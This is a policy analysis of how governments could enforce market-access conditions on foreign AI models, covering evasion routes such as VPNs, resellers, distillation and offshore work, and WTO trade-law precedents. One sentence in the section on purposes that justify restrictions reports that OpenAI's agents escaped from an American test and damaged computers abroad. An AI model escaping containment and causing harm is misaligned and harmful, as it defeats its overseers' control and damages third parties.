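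South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek on 17 February 2025. Existing users could continue, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025), and the website remained open, according to Nover's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* credited the halt with sending users to ChatGPT, whose daily users in Korea rose from 760,766 on the 16th to 855,979 on the 18th. But the 16th was a Sunday and the 18th a Tuesday, and ChatGPT had been growing for weeks, so these figures are weak evidence of where DeepSeek's users went.

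The Korean restriction did change DeepSeek's conduct. The company returned to the app stores on 28 April after publishing a Korean privacy policy, disclosing which foreign companies received users' data and letting users refuse to have their data used for training (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* lists the changes). So a block with obvious gaps can still get a developer to comply. But these demands were easy to meet, and the regulator had not yet been able to verify compliance with one of them, that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to a ByteDance subsidiary. DeepSeek would have found it much harder to accept a demand to open its laboratory to inspectors.

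### Age checks and gambling payments

Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages have given governments more recent experience with location masking. After Britain began enforcing such checks in July 2025, the communications regulator Ofcom estimated that daily VPN use rose from about 650,000 people to over 1.4 million in mid-August. By November it had fallen to about 900,000.

American states introduced similar laws at different times, so David Lang and colleagues could compare Google searches in states with and without them. Three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that ignored the law had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. Many people seem to have found it easier to switch to a site that broke the rules than to disguise where they were. Similarly, foreign AI developers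 that comply with a market condition could lose customers to those that ignore it, unless the government also blocks the developers that don't comply.

Blocking payments to a service gives it less reason to break the rules. In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for illegal online bets, and regulators later required banks and card networks to have procedures for stopping them. PartyGaming, a company listed in London that earned most of its revenue from Americans, left the US market at once. Its privately owned competitor PokerStars stayed and took over many of the players.

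In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and two other poker companies, alleging that they had disguised players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. Prosecutors also seized the companies' web addresses. PokerStars left the American market and agreed in 2012 to pay $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. Offshore betting continued. The American Gaming Association estimated in 2022 that Americans bet about $64 billion a year with illegal operators, though it represents legal casinos and has an interest in a high figure.

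The payment rules drove out PartyGaming, which had shareholders and a reputation to protect, within days, but removing a company that was willing to take risks took five years and criminal charges. A Chinese laboratory with foreign investors or a stock-market listing might behave like PartyGaming. American prosecutors would have far less power over a state-backed laboratory whose managers never leave China. Payment firms also have nothing to block when a service is free, as DeepSeek's chatbot is.

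### Resellers and concealed models

Resellers buy access to a model where it is allowed and sell it where it is not. The best evidence of their scale comes from trade in the other direction, into China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on more than 16 million exchanges obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that some of this access came through commercial resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. These are a competitor's allegations. Anthropic was trying to keep these customers out, whereas a foreign developer excluded from the home market would welcome the sales and have no reason to look for the reseller.

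The home government could make its own cloud providers check their customers' identities and refuse to host resellers. The first such proposals covered companies that rent large amounts of computing for training. *Beyond Training* explains that the checks are harder when a model is in use, because providers must handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. It rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already on sale. None is adequate against a company that runs the model, has a state's resources and wants to deceive the regulator, for example about which model is answering.

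A seller can also conceal from customers which model its product uses, as Anysphere's customers found when an outsider identified the Moonshot model in its coding software. The government can require sellers to name their models and punish false statements. That would deter established companies, but a small developer abroad who sells a browser extension has little to fear. Researchers are working on fingerprints that would identify a model from its answers, but further training may make them less reliable.

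A developer can also use distillation, training a new model on the excluded model's outputs, so that the new model contains no copy of the excluded one. Regulators enforcing an origin-based ban then have to decide how much Chinese output makes an American model Chinese, and the developer's records may be the only evidence. A safety test avoids this question because it measures what the new model can do, wherever its training data came from.

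### Downloads and work done abroad

Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs let people run compressed versions on their own computers. American law can reach hosting sites and cloud providers, as MacCarthy argues, but it would miss copies already on private computers.

Gomes objects that restrictions without a monitored alternative push people toward unmonitored options, such as private machines and foreign providers. He suggests pairing any restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and favours chips that can report what they are running. His evidence, which includes chip smuggling and the growth of open models, makes this displacement plausible but does not measure it. The argument is stronger for ordinary users than for people planning an attack, who would avoid a monitored service anyway.

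In the last route, the excluded model never enters the country. An American company could hire an engineering firm in Vietnam that uses the model and sends back a finished design. The design would carry no trace of the model, just as a circuit board carries no trace of the CFCs used to clean it. The government could enforce the condition through the American buyer by making it responsible for the tools its suppliers use. A large buyer could restrict those tools in its contracts and inspect suppliers' records, but nobody would check a freelancer who writes a program over a weekend.

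### Legal ways round the EU's AI Act

Some companies will avoid a condition without breaking it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how they could do this under the EU's AI Act. It borrows the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and it considers only methods that would save a company money. It sorts these methods into three groups, which are escaping the Act's scope, claiming an exemption and moving into a category with lighter duties.

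The EU AI Act covers a foreign company's AI system if people in the EU use its output. A company could run the system elsewhere and have an employee there use the output to make a decision that affects a European. It could then argue that only the human decision entered the EU. Ordinary software could take the employee's place, for example by turning an AI system's labels for a video into a single search tag and sending that tag to Europe. The regulator could respond that the Act's recitals say it should cover output intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention. A court would have to decide how far that coverage extends.

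Exemptions and categories offer other possibilities:

- A company could classify commercial work as scientific research, and let the results find their way into products later.
- It could publish a model under an open licence but leave out documentation, or release one that hardly anybody can afford to run.
- It could describe a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, because the Act puts heavier duties on systems built for high-risk uses.

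Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for a system, or up to 17% of development costs. The Act's largest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, give companies a reason to prefer lawful avoidance to breaking the rules. But the 2025 study found little avoidance of the Act, and most of its evidence comes from other fields. Seed producers, for instance, used radiation and chemicals to create crops that resembled genetically modified ones but fell outside the EU's rules for them. Courts do not always accept arguments that a law does not apply. Google told a court in Illinois that a state privacy law did not apply because the processing happened on remote servers, and the court refused to dismiss the case.

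A legislator can close many of these gaps by placing the duty on the business that uses the result domestically. Then it matters less where the servers are or who looked at the output before it arrived. The duty would still work only if the business knows, or has to find out, how its supplier did the work.

### Large companies and individuals

Most ways around the condition are much less attractive to a large company than to an individual. A bank that used an excluded model would leave evidence in invoices, software records and cloud accounts, and its employees could report it. Its auditors, insurers and customers also ask questions. The saving from a cheaper model is small compared with the possible fine and the cost of replacing the model in a hurry.

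*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking beyond the model and regulating uses of AI, including the whole chain of companies behind each use. General-purpose AI reaches people through many companies, and its risks depend heavily on how each one uses it. This approach works well for hiring or lending, where the business is easy to find. It does less about a model that can help build a biological weapon, because someone who wants to build one will not be running a regulated business.

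Companies also don't fully control which AI tools their staff use. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. An organisation that suspects one employee counts the same as one with proof of widespread use, so the figure is probably a better guide to how many organisations are affected than to how much prohibited use there is. An employee using a prohibited chatbot also brings its developer much less money than a company-wide contract would.

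Individuals are hard to police, and a government probably should not try. Searching laptops for model files would be intrusive and unpopular, and most of the people it caught would be students and hobbyists. In practice, a market condition would constrain large companies the most, small ones less, and individuals hardly at all.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The American export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much easier it is for a government to control a company at home than one abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day.

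It did so because it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Foreigners living and working legally in the United States were particularly hard to identify, since they connect from American addresses and pay with American cards. On 26 June, four days before lifting the limits, the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos.

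A market-access condition would be easier to apply than a rule based on citizenship, because it depends on where the customer is. A cooperative provider can restrict access by location quickly, as OpenAI did in Italy. It will make mistakes about people using VPNs, but it won't have to shut down everywhere. A government should still avoid wording that forces providers to establish facts they have never recorded, and should give them time to prepare.

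The order may also make later conditions easier to enforce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A provider that checked passports would know far more about where its customers live. Users would lose a good deal of privacy, and people without the right documents could lose access.

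Customers who lose one model can switch to another. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. They also report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. That share was under 2% in late 2024, and most of the rise probably came before the order. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to change models, so they would be among the first to find a replacement or a way round the rule if a home government excluded a foreign model.

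### How much evasion a condition can tolerate

If the aim is to change what a foreign developer does, a condition can tolerate a lot of evasion. Evasion reduces the profit that a developer loses by staying out, so the developer complies when

(1 − share of home-market profit kept through evasion) × home-market profit > total cost of complying

The invented company in the earlier comparison makes $5,000 million of yearly profit in the home market and has a total compliance cost of $1,100 million. It would comply even if evasion let it keep three quarters of that profit, because it would still lose $1,250 million by staying out. It would stop complying only if it could keep more than 78%. A company with the same compliance cost but only $1,200 million of profit at home would stop once it could keep more than about 8%.

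The pressure a market condition puts on a developer depends on the profit at stake, not the number of users. Suppose large businesses supply 80% of the developer's profit in that market and obey the rule, while customers who supply half of the rest get round it. The developer then keeps at most 10% of that profit, and less if resellers take a cut. Enforcement should therefore concentrate on corporate contracts, payment firms and cloud providers, and leave students with VPNs alone. Free downloads of open weights do not weaken the pressure, since they bring the developer little money.

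Even a small amount of evasion can defeat a condition meant to keep a dangerous model out. Suppose a million people in the home country would use the model, and 100 of them would try to do serious harm with it. A condition that cut use by 95% would leave 50,000 users. Only five would-be attackers would remain if they gave up as easily as everyone else, but they are likely to be more determined. If four in five found a way round, 80 would remain, and the condition would have stopped only 20% of the would-be attackers. It would not affect attackers in other countries.

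The home government's best chance with a hosted model is to get the provider, or the provider's government, to cut off attackers everywhere. For an open-weight model, the market condition would have to discourage the developer from publishing the weights at all, but developers that give their models away have the least home-market revenue to lose.

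## What trade law allows

A government that enforces a condition on foreign AI developers may have to defend it against those developers' governments. The main place to do so is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have agreed to limits on how they restrict one another's trade. A member can take a complaint to a panel, usually of three trade experts. Until December 2019, the loser could appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. No panel has ruled on a restriction on AI models, so lawyers argue from cases about online betting, shrimp, sealskins and freight traffic.

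### Whether a model is a good or a service

The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A phone, car or robot with a model inside is a good. A hosted model is almost certainly a service, which the provider supplies across the border each time it answers a request from abroad.

Downloaded weights are harder to classify because WTO members have never agreed whether a file sent over the internet is a good, like the same file on a disk, or a service. In a 2009 case about publications and music, the Appellate Body held that China's promise to let foreigners distribute sound recordings covered online sales as well as discs. The ruling suggests that downloads are closer to services, and that an old promise can cover a technology that came later.

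Classification as a good or a service matters because the duties differ. Under GATT, a member may not ban imports of any product or treat them worse than domestic products, unless an exception applies. Under GATS, a member must treat all foreign countries' services equally, apart from exemptions it listed in advance. It must open its market and treat foreign suppliers as well as its own only in sectors where it has promised to do so.

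Most countries made these promises in the 1990s, using a list of services that has no entry for AI. The United States and the EU both made broad promises on computer services, including data processing, which probably cover hosted chatbots. A government could object that a model giving medical advice belongs under medical services, where it promised less. Trager and colleagues, whose 2023 proposal for certifying countries has a legal appendix, accept that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all, but they assume that it does, partly because of the 2009 ruling.

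### US–Gambling and the quota of zero

Suppose the United States barred the supply of frontier models from countries whose oversight it had not approved, and China, one of those countries, complained about the effect on hosted models. A panel would first ask whether the United States had promised to let such services in.

Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country that licensed online betting companies, brought the leading case on this point in 2003. Three US federal laws barred those companies from taking bets from Americans. The United States had promised access for "other recreational services". It said it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body held in 2005 that the promise covered it.

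The United States also argued that the market-access duty prohibits only numerical limits, and that its laws contained no numbers. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that a total ban on a promised service is a limit of zero. It relied partly on negotiators' guidelines from 1993, which gave nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a "zero quota".

The American rule on frontier models would set a quota of zero for developers in every unapproved country, and an origin-based ban would look even more like the negotiators' example. A safety test that any developer can pass concerns the quality of a service more than the number of suppliers, so it would probably fall under a separate GATS article, which requires standards to be objective, transparent and no more burdensome than necessary. The Appellate Body declined to draw an exact line between limits on quantity and rules about quality.

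The betting case may also leave room for rules aimed at buyers. The original panel found that state laws against placing bets, as opposed to taking them, did not limit market access, and the Appellate Body did not rule on the question. A rule forbidding American businesses to use unapproved models might therefore fall outside the market-access duty, though it would still have to treat foreign countries equally.

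A member can also withdraw a promise if it compensates the countries that lose by it. The United States began doing this for gambling in 2007. Withdrawing promises on computer services would require far more compensation, because so much other trade depends on those services and American companies are among their biggest sellers.

### Equal treatment and EC–Seal Products

Under the most-favoured-nation duty in GATS, WTO members must treat services from any other member at least as well as like services from any other country. This duty applies even where a country has promised no market access. The American rule appears to break it, because the rule would admit a British model and refuse a Chinese one with identical abilities.

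The United States could answer that the two services are not alike, because a competent regulator supervised only one of them. Argentina had some success with a similar argument. It had imposed tougher rules on service suppliers from countries that did not share tax information, and Panama complained. In 2016 the Appellate Body held that a panel may presume services are alike only when a measure distinguishes between them by origin alone. Because Argentina's distinction also depended on the foreign government's conduct, the Appellate Body found that the panel should have compared the services themselves, and it reversed the panel's finding of discrimination.

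This helps a rule based on oversight but not a ban on Chinese models as such. Even that rule may fail, because businesses switch between British and Chinese models that do the same work, and a panel that compared them as competitors would probably find them alike.

A rule can discriminate without mentioning any country. In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because its public objected to cruel hunting, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the exemption, and most of Canada's and Norway's did not. In EC–Seal Products, the Appellate Body held in 2014 that the ban broke GATT's duty of equal treatment. It added that a government's good reasons for a rule count only under GATT's exceptions.

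A test of models with their safeguards removed would exclude the most capable open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, so China could call the test discriminatory too. The United States would then have to justify it by the danger of models that anyone can alter, which is much easier than justifying a ban by country.

GATS does allow some favouritism toward well-regulated countries. A member may accept another country's licences or certificates as proof that a supplier meets the member's standards, if it gives other members a fair chance to show that their licences or certificates are as good. A country that required tests for all models could rely on this provision to exempt those from approved countries. The American rule offers nothing to developers from unapproved countries, so the provision would do much less to justify it.

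### Purposes that can justify a restriction

A measure that breaks these duties is still lawful if it meets the conditions of an exception. GATT and GATS both list acceptable purposes, including protecting public morals and human life or health. GATS also covers public order when a fundamental interest of society is under serious threat. In the betting case, the Appellate Body accepted that American concerns about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children qualified as public morals or public order.

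Keeping out models that help people make biological weapons or break into hospitals' computers would easily qualify, but protecting domestic developers from cheaper competitors would not. Neither agreement lists leakage as a purpose, so a government defending an AI border measure would have to argue that leakage matters because development abroad endangers people at home. OpenAI's agents escaped from an American test and damaged computers in Germany and Australia, which is good evidence that a laboratory can cause such harm in other countries.

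The closest ruling on leakage concerns palm oil. The EU limited how much palm-oil fuel could count toward its renewable energy targets because growing crops for fuel can push food farming into forests elsewhere. In a 2024 report on Malaysia's complaint, a panel accepted that the EU could act against this indirect effect. But it faulted the EU for not reviewing its data in time and for how it designed the certificates that exempted low-risk fuel. A panel would probably ask an AI regulator for evidence too, and there is no estimate of how much AI development leaks abroad.

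### Necessity

The measure must usually be necessary for its purpose. Trager and colleagues' appendix sets out what a panel considers:

- how important the purpose is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how severely it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think AI safety is clearly important enough. They say the measure's contribution and the alternatives to it depend on its design. They conclude that import controls would probably pass if they reduced the risk and followed internationally agreed standards.

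Those conditions are hard to meet in 2026 because governments have not agreed on such standards. The evidence on evasion would also weaken the government's case, because China would argue that the ban contributed little to safety if most determined attackers could still reach an excluded model through a VPN or a downloaded copy.

China would probably also propose a model-by-model test as the less restrictive alternative. The complaining country must name the alternative, and the defending country must then explain why it would not work. In the betting case, the panel said that the United States should first have held talks with Antigua. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding because talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative to a law, and it held that the American laws were necessary.

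The United States has a better argument under EC–Seal Products. Canada and Norway said that the EU could have admitted products certified as coming from humane hunts. The panel doubted that anyone could reliably check how hunters had killed each animal, and the Appellate Body agreed that this alternative was not reasonably available. The United States could likewise argue that model testing is not a reasonably available alternative, because testing the model on sale cannot detect a more dangerous one kept in the developer's laboratory.

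This is the best legal argument for judging countries, but it works only if approving a country brings its unreleased models under control. If an approved country's regulator exempted its military laboratories, or rarely inspected civilian ones, the rule would miss the models that were supposed to justify it. China could also offer to let American inspectors examine individual companies, which would be less restrictive than excluding them all.

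### US–Shrimp and arbitrary discrimination

Even a necessary measure fails if the government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where similar conditions prevail, or uses it as a disguised restriction on trade. This test comes from the opening words of the article on exceptions. In the cases described here, more measures have failed it than have failed the necessity test.

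The United States lost the betting case at this step. An American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take bets remotely, and the United States could not show that its ban also applied to them. An AI rule would have the same flaw if it held foreign open-weight models to a standard but exempted the American ones that the government was subsidising.

US–Shrimp is the main ruling on conditions that depend on another country's laws. In the early 1990s, two GATT panels ruled against American bans on tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins, and many lawyers concluded that a country could not restrict imports because of how foreigners produced them. A 1989 American law raised the same issue by banning shrimp from countries that did not, like the United States, require trawlers to fit their nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged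 the ban.

The Appellate Body held in 1998 that a government may sometimes make access to its market depend on other countries' policies. It accepted the aim of protecting turtles, noting that the species migrate through American waters, but found serious faults in how the United States had gone about it. An AI rule could easily repeat them:

| Fault in the shrimp rule | Equivalent in an AI rule |
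|---|---|
| Other countries had to adopt essentially the American programme | Approving only countries whose AI laws copy the home country's |
| The United States negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but not seriously with the complainants | Offering certification talks to allies and none to China |
| Caribbean countries had three years to adapt, and the complainants had four months | Giving friendly countries longer to comply |
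| Officials refused shrimp caught with safe nets if the country lacked approval | Refusing a model that meets every standard because of where its developer is |
| Applicants got no hearing, written reasons or appeal | Deciding in private which countries qualify |

The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Countries could now qualify with a programme that differed from the American one but was comparably effective. Shrimp from boats with turtle-safe nets could enter even if the country lacked approval. American officials also began serious talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. Howse, a trade-law scholar, regards the two Appellate Body rulings as a fundamental departure from the tuna cases.

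A market-access condition based on a country's AI laws could therefore survive a legal challenge if the government negotiated with everyone, accepted different methods that worked equally well and let individual developers apply for access. The EU did something similar when it readmitted the airline Garuda while still banning other Indonesian airlines. The rule also has to be public and open to challenge. If officials applied something like the secret American safety framework of July 2026 to foreign models, they would repeat the last fault in the table.

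### Russia–Traffic in Transit and the security exception

Both agreements also let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. This exception has no test for arbitrary discrimination, so it is the natural defence for an origin-based ban. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, and the one most likely to cover AI is a war or other emergency in international relations.

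For decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could review a country's claim that a trade restriction was needed for its security. The first ruling came in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. From 2016 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods travelling through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that each country alone could judge what its security required, and the United States supported that position.

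The panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists. The emergency has to be something like armed conflict or a crisis of similar gravity, not an ordinary political or economic dispute. Once there is one, a government has wide freedom to decide what its essential interests are and how to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure is a plausible response to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

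The United States could have trouble meeting that standard against China. In 2022 another panel rejected its security defence of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry a "China" label, partly because the two sides were still trading and cooperating in most areas. China could point to the hundreds of billions of dollars of goods it sells to the United States each year and to President Trump's friendly meeting with Xi in November 2026. A serious AI incident that Washington blamed on Beijing could change the assessment. The United States still maintains that panels have no power to review its security decisions, and it appealed the Hong Kong ruling.

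The table compares three designs for a rule on hosted models at each step:

| Step | Test for every model | Approval of the developer's country | Ban by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access, where promised | Probably lawful | A quota of zero for unapproved countries | A quota of zero |
| Equal treatment | Lawful unless it mainly excludes one country's models | Probably a breach | A clear breach |
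| Necessity | Fairly easy to show | Possible, if tests cannot reach unreleased models | Difficult, since safe models are excluded too |
| Arbitrary discrimination | Must cover domestic models | Must be flexible and let individual developers apply | Very difficult |
| Security exception | Rarely needed | Useful in a real emergency | The main defence |

Testing every model on sale would be the easiest measure to defend under trade law, but it would reduce leakage the least. A condition on the exporting country could reduce leakage further, though the government imposing it would have to prove more to justify it.

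### The legal dispute over the carbon charge

A border charge raises different questions from a ban, and a WTO panel is about to consider some of them in a dispute over the EU's carbon border charge. Russia asked for talks in May 2025, and the EU declined. In July 2026 the EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel, as members may do once. Members established the panel on 25 September (Ziegler 2026, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*).

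Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists the parts of the mechanism that Russia challenges, including the reporting duties, the method for calculating emissions, the default values and the verification rules. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026) reports that Russia also claims free carbon allowances for European companies amount to an export subsidy.

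The EU says that the mechanism complies with WTO rules and that it will take part in the case to support the trading system, but that Russia cannot expect to rely on those rules while it wages war on Ukraine. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, notes that the EU has suspended its WTO obligations toward Russia to protect its essential security. If the panel accepted that argument, it might say little about the carbon charge itself, leaving other countries unsure whether such a charge is lawful.

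Lawyers disagree about what kind of measure the charge is. Magnaghi, in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals*, explains that a charge falls under GATT's tariff rules if importing the product triggers it, and under the rules on internal taxes if something that happens inside the country does, such as a sale. GATT also allows a charge at the border that matches an internal tax on the like domestic product. She argues that several features of the EU's mechanism would breach the duties of equal treatment:

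- the products it covers
- the countries it exempts
- the way it calculates emissions
- the credit it gives for foreign carbon prices

The result would then depend on the exceptions, above all on the test for arbitrary discrimination. Magnaghi says that a panel should interpret that test in light of the climate-law principle that poorer countries have lighter duties. The EU fully exempts only countries that join its carbon market or link their own to it, which resembles the first shrimp rule's demand for an identical programme. The EU can reply that it also deducts carbon prices paid in China, India and elsewhere, so other countries do not have to copy its system. But it gives no credit to a country that cuts emissions through regulations instead of prices.

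An AI charge would be harder to defend if it matched no domestic price. Magnaghi notes that an American proposal to charge for foreign pollution without a domestic carbon price would need separate legal analysis. A fee equal to a foreign developer's estimated savings on safety raises the same problem, because domestic developers pay no such fee. If everyone selling a model in the home market had to buy a compute permit, the government could defend the requirement as an internal measure, because foreign and domestic sellers would face the same rule.

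Free permits for domestic laboratories would be less risky than free carbon allowances in one respect, because the WTO's agreement on subsidies covers goods but not services, and GATS only commits members to negotiate about subsidies for services. A foreign developer that had to pay for its permits could still complain that it was treated worse than domestic developers if the country issuing the permits had promised equal treatment in computer services.

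### Trade bans under a treaty

The ozone treaty's bans on trade with outsiders also appear to conflict with GATT obligations, since they treat the same chemical differently depending on whether the country it comes from has joined. During the 1987 negotiations, a GATT legal adviser told governments that the exceptions for health or conservation could cover the bans. No country ever challenged them, and eventually every country joined the treaty, leaving no outsiders to object.

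The treaty's design would have helped in a dispute. It exempted outsiders that followed its rules, so the bans depended on a country's conduct and not only on its membership. Any government could join, and members had negotiated openly before they restricted trade. The Appellate Body later found these features missing from the American shrimp rule.

An AI treaty with similar provisions would be much easier to defend than one government's own rule, because members would have accepted the trade bans among themselves. A country that stayed out could still complain, and a case brought by China would be much more important than any the ozone treaty could have produced.

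Trager and colleagues rely heavily on international agreement of this kind in their appendix. They also argue that their import controls would qualify under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which allows product rules for safety and national security and favours rules that follow international standards. An International AI Organization could write those standards. This argument could help justify controls on cars or robots that contain a model, but the agreement does not cover services.

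The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may not cover every rule about goods. In EC–Seal Products, the Appellate Body reversed a finding that the EU's ban was a technical regulation, because the ban depended on who had hunted the seal and why, which are not characteristics of the product. A rule about how a developer trained the AI model in a car might fall outside the agreement for the same reason. The appendix says only that trade restrictions can "arguably" apply to how a product was made.

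The appendix concludes that, at first sight, AI import controls are compatible with trade law. Its case that the controls serve an important purpose and are necessary is persuasive, but it contains little on countries' commitments on services or on arbitrary discrimination, the two points on which the United States lost the betting case.

### Bans on demanding source code

Newer trade agreements have rules for digital products. Some of these rules bar a government from demanding a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, before allowing its sale. They protect companies from having to give their technology to foreign officials who might pass it to competitors, but they could also obstruct a regulator trying to examine how a developer trained its model.

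The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada limits governments' power to demand source code, including algorithms expressed in it. A regulator may still require a company to provide its code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure. It's unclear whether a routine check of every new model would be specific enough. The EU's trade agreement with Britain leaves more room for such checks, since it confirms that the general exceptions can cover a certification procedure.

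Most model testing would not involve these source-code clauses. Testers can question a hosted model through its API without seeing any code. A model's weights probably do not count as source code, because they are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Inspecting a laboratory's training software would be more likely to cause a dispute.

Neither the United States nor the EU has a source-code clause with China, so these clauses would mostly protect developers based in friendly countries. In October 2023 the United States also withdrew its support for a source-code rule in WTO talks on electronic commerce, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text that other members finished in 2024 has no such rule.

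### The end of the ban on digital duties

From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. This moratorium would have ruled out a tariff on foreign AI services. It expired on 30 March 2026, when a conference of trade ministers in Cameroon failed to renew it. According to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), the moratorium covered software and audiovisual content, among other things.

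Ministers could not agree on how long to extend the moratorium. In USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US Trade Representative says that 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Members took no decision on the moratorium at their October meeting either, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

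Few governments are likely to start charging duties on electronic transmissions soon. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank, points to the practical difficulties. A customs authority would have to detect each transmission, value it and establish where it came from. For an AI service, it would have to do this for millions of small requests a day, many of which pass through servers in a third country.

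A smaller group of WTO members has written a ban on such duties into an agreement on electronic commerce. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that 67 members are taking part and that opponents have blocked the agreement's recognition as a WTO agreement. The participants are trying to bring it into force among themselves in the meantime. The EU and China are both in the group, so the agreement could prevent the EU from putting a customs duty on Chinese AI services even though the moratorium has lapsed.

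The moratorium never stopped governments from taxing digital services inside their borders, as long as they kept their other commitments. A per-model fee or compute permit that both domestic and foreign developers had to buy would be an internal charge, so its legality depends little on the moratorium. The lapse matters more for a charge that only imports would pay, like the leakage tariff economists proposed for carbon.

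### What a ruling is worth without an appeals body

The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted.

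WTO panels still hear cases, but the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals. The panel's report is then not binding, and the winner cannot get WTO permission to retaliate. The United States appealed in this way in February 2026 in a case about its clean-energy tax credits, and the EU did so in September 2025 in a case about its duties on Indonesian biodiesel. If China won a case against a US market-access condition on AI models, the United States could do the same.

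The EU and China both belong to an interim arrangement in which about a third of WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators, whose decisions bind them. The United States has not joined. If China challenged a market-access condition on AI, it could therefore win a binding ruling against the EU, but almost certainly not against the United States. A cap on frontier training would most likely need a border measure in the American market, so WTO law would probably not stop the measure directly.

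Even when a country wins a binding WTO ruling, the process can be slow and the remedy weak. Antigua brought its betting complaint against the United States in March 2003, and arbitrators set the amount of permitted retaliation in December 2007. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion a year and was allowed $21 million. It could retaliate by suspending protection of American copyrights and patents, but it has never done so on a significant scale, and the United States never gave Antigua's betting companies the access they had won. WTO remedies also do not compensate for past losses, so an AI developer excluded from a market for nearly five years could not recover the sales it lost over several generations of models.

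Governments that lose trade disputes sometimes change their rules, if reluctantly. After the palm-oil cases, the European Commission adopted amendments in April 2026, but the European Parliament rejected them that July. By then Indonesia had asked for permission to retaliate, although it and the EU had agreed in June on the order of the remaining steps, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

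A ruling can also justify countermeasures outside the WTO. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate against a country that loses before a panel and then appeals to the defunct Appellate Body. China could act similarly and present its response as enforcement of the rules, which would make it easier for third countries to support. A government that had lost would also struggle to persuade others to adopt the same condition, and an AI measure needs their participation to put pressure on a country with a large domestic market.

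At the October 2026 meeting, the United States repeated that reforming the rule of equal treatment among trading partners is one of its priorities, Trade β Blog reports. If it succeeded, bans based on country of origin would become easier to defend. Other governments could then also use them against American AI developers, which earn far more abroad than Chinese developers do.
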